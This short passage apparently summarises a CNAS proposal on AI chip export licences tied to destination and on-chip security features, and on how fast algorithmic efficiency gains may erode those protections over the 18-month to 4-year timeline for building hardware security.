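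CNAS proposes export licences that depend on both the destination and the chip's security features. A government could accept lighter protection on chips for a company with a modest, fixed use and demand more for buyers competing at the frontier. It would then treat efficiency as an alternative to breaking a chip only for buyers who can meet their needs that way. But the lightly protected chips would be the easiest to break, so buyers who want to match frontier developers would try to get them second-hand. The licences would work only if officials could check that the chips stayed where they were sold.

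CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to build adequate hardware security. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, algorithms would become about 5 to 80 times more efficient in that time. Designers who start now should therefore estimate how many chips an attacker would need based on the algorithms expected when their designs are in use.
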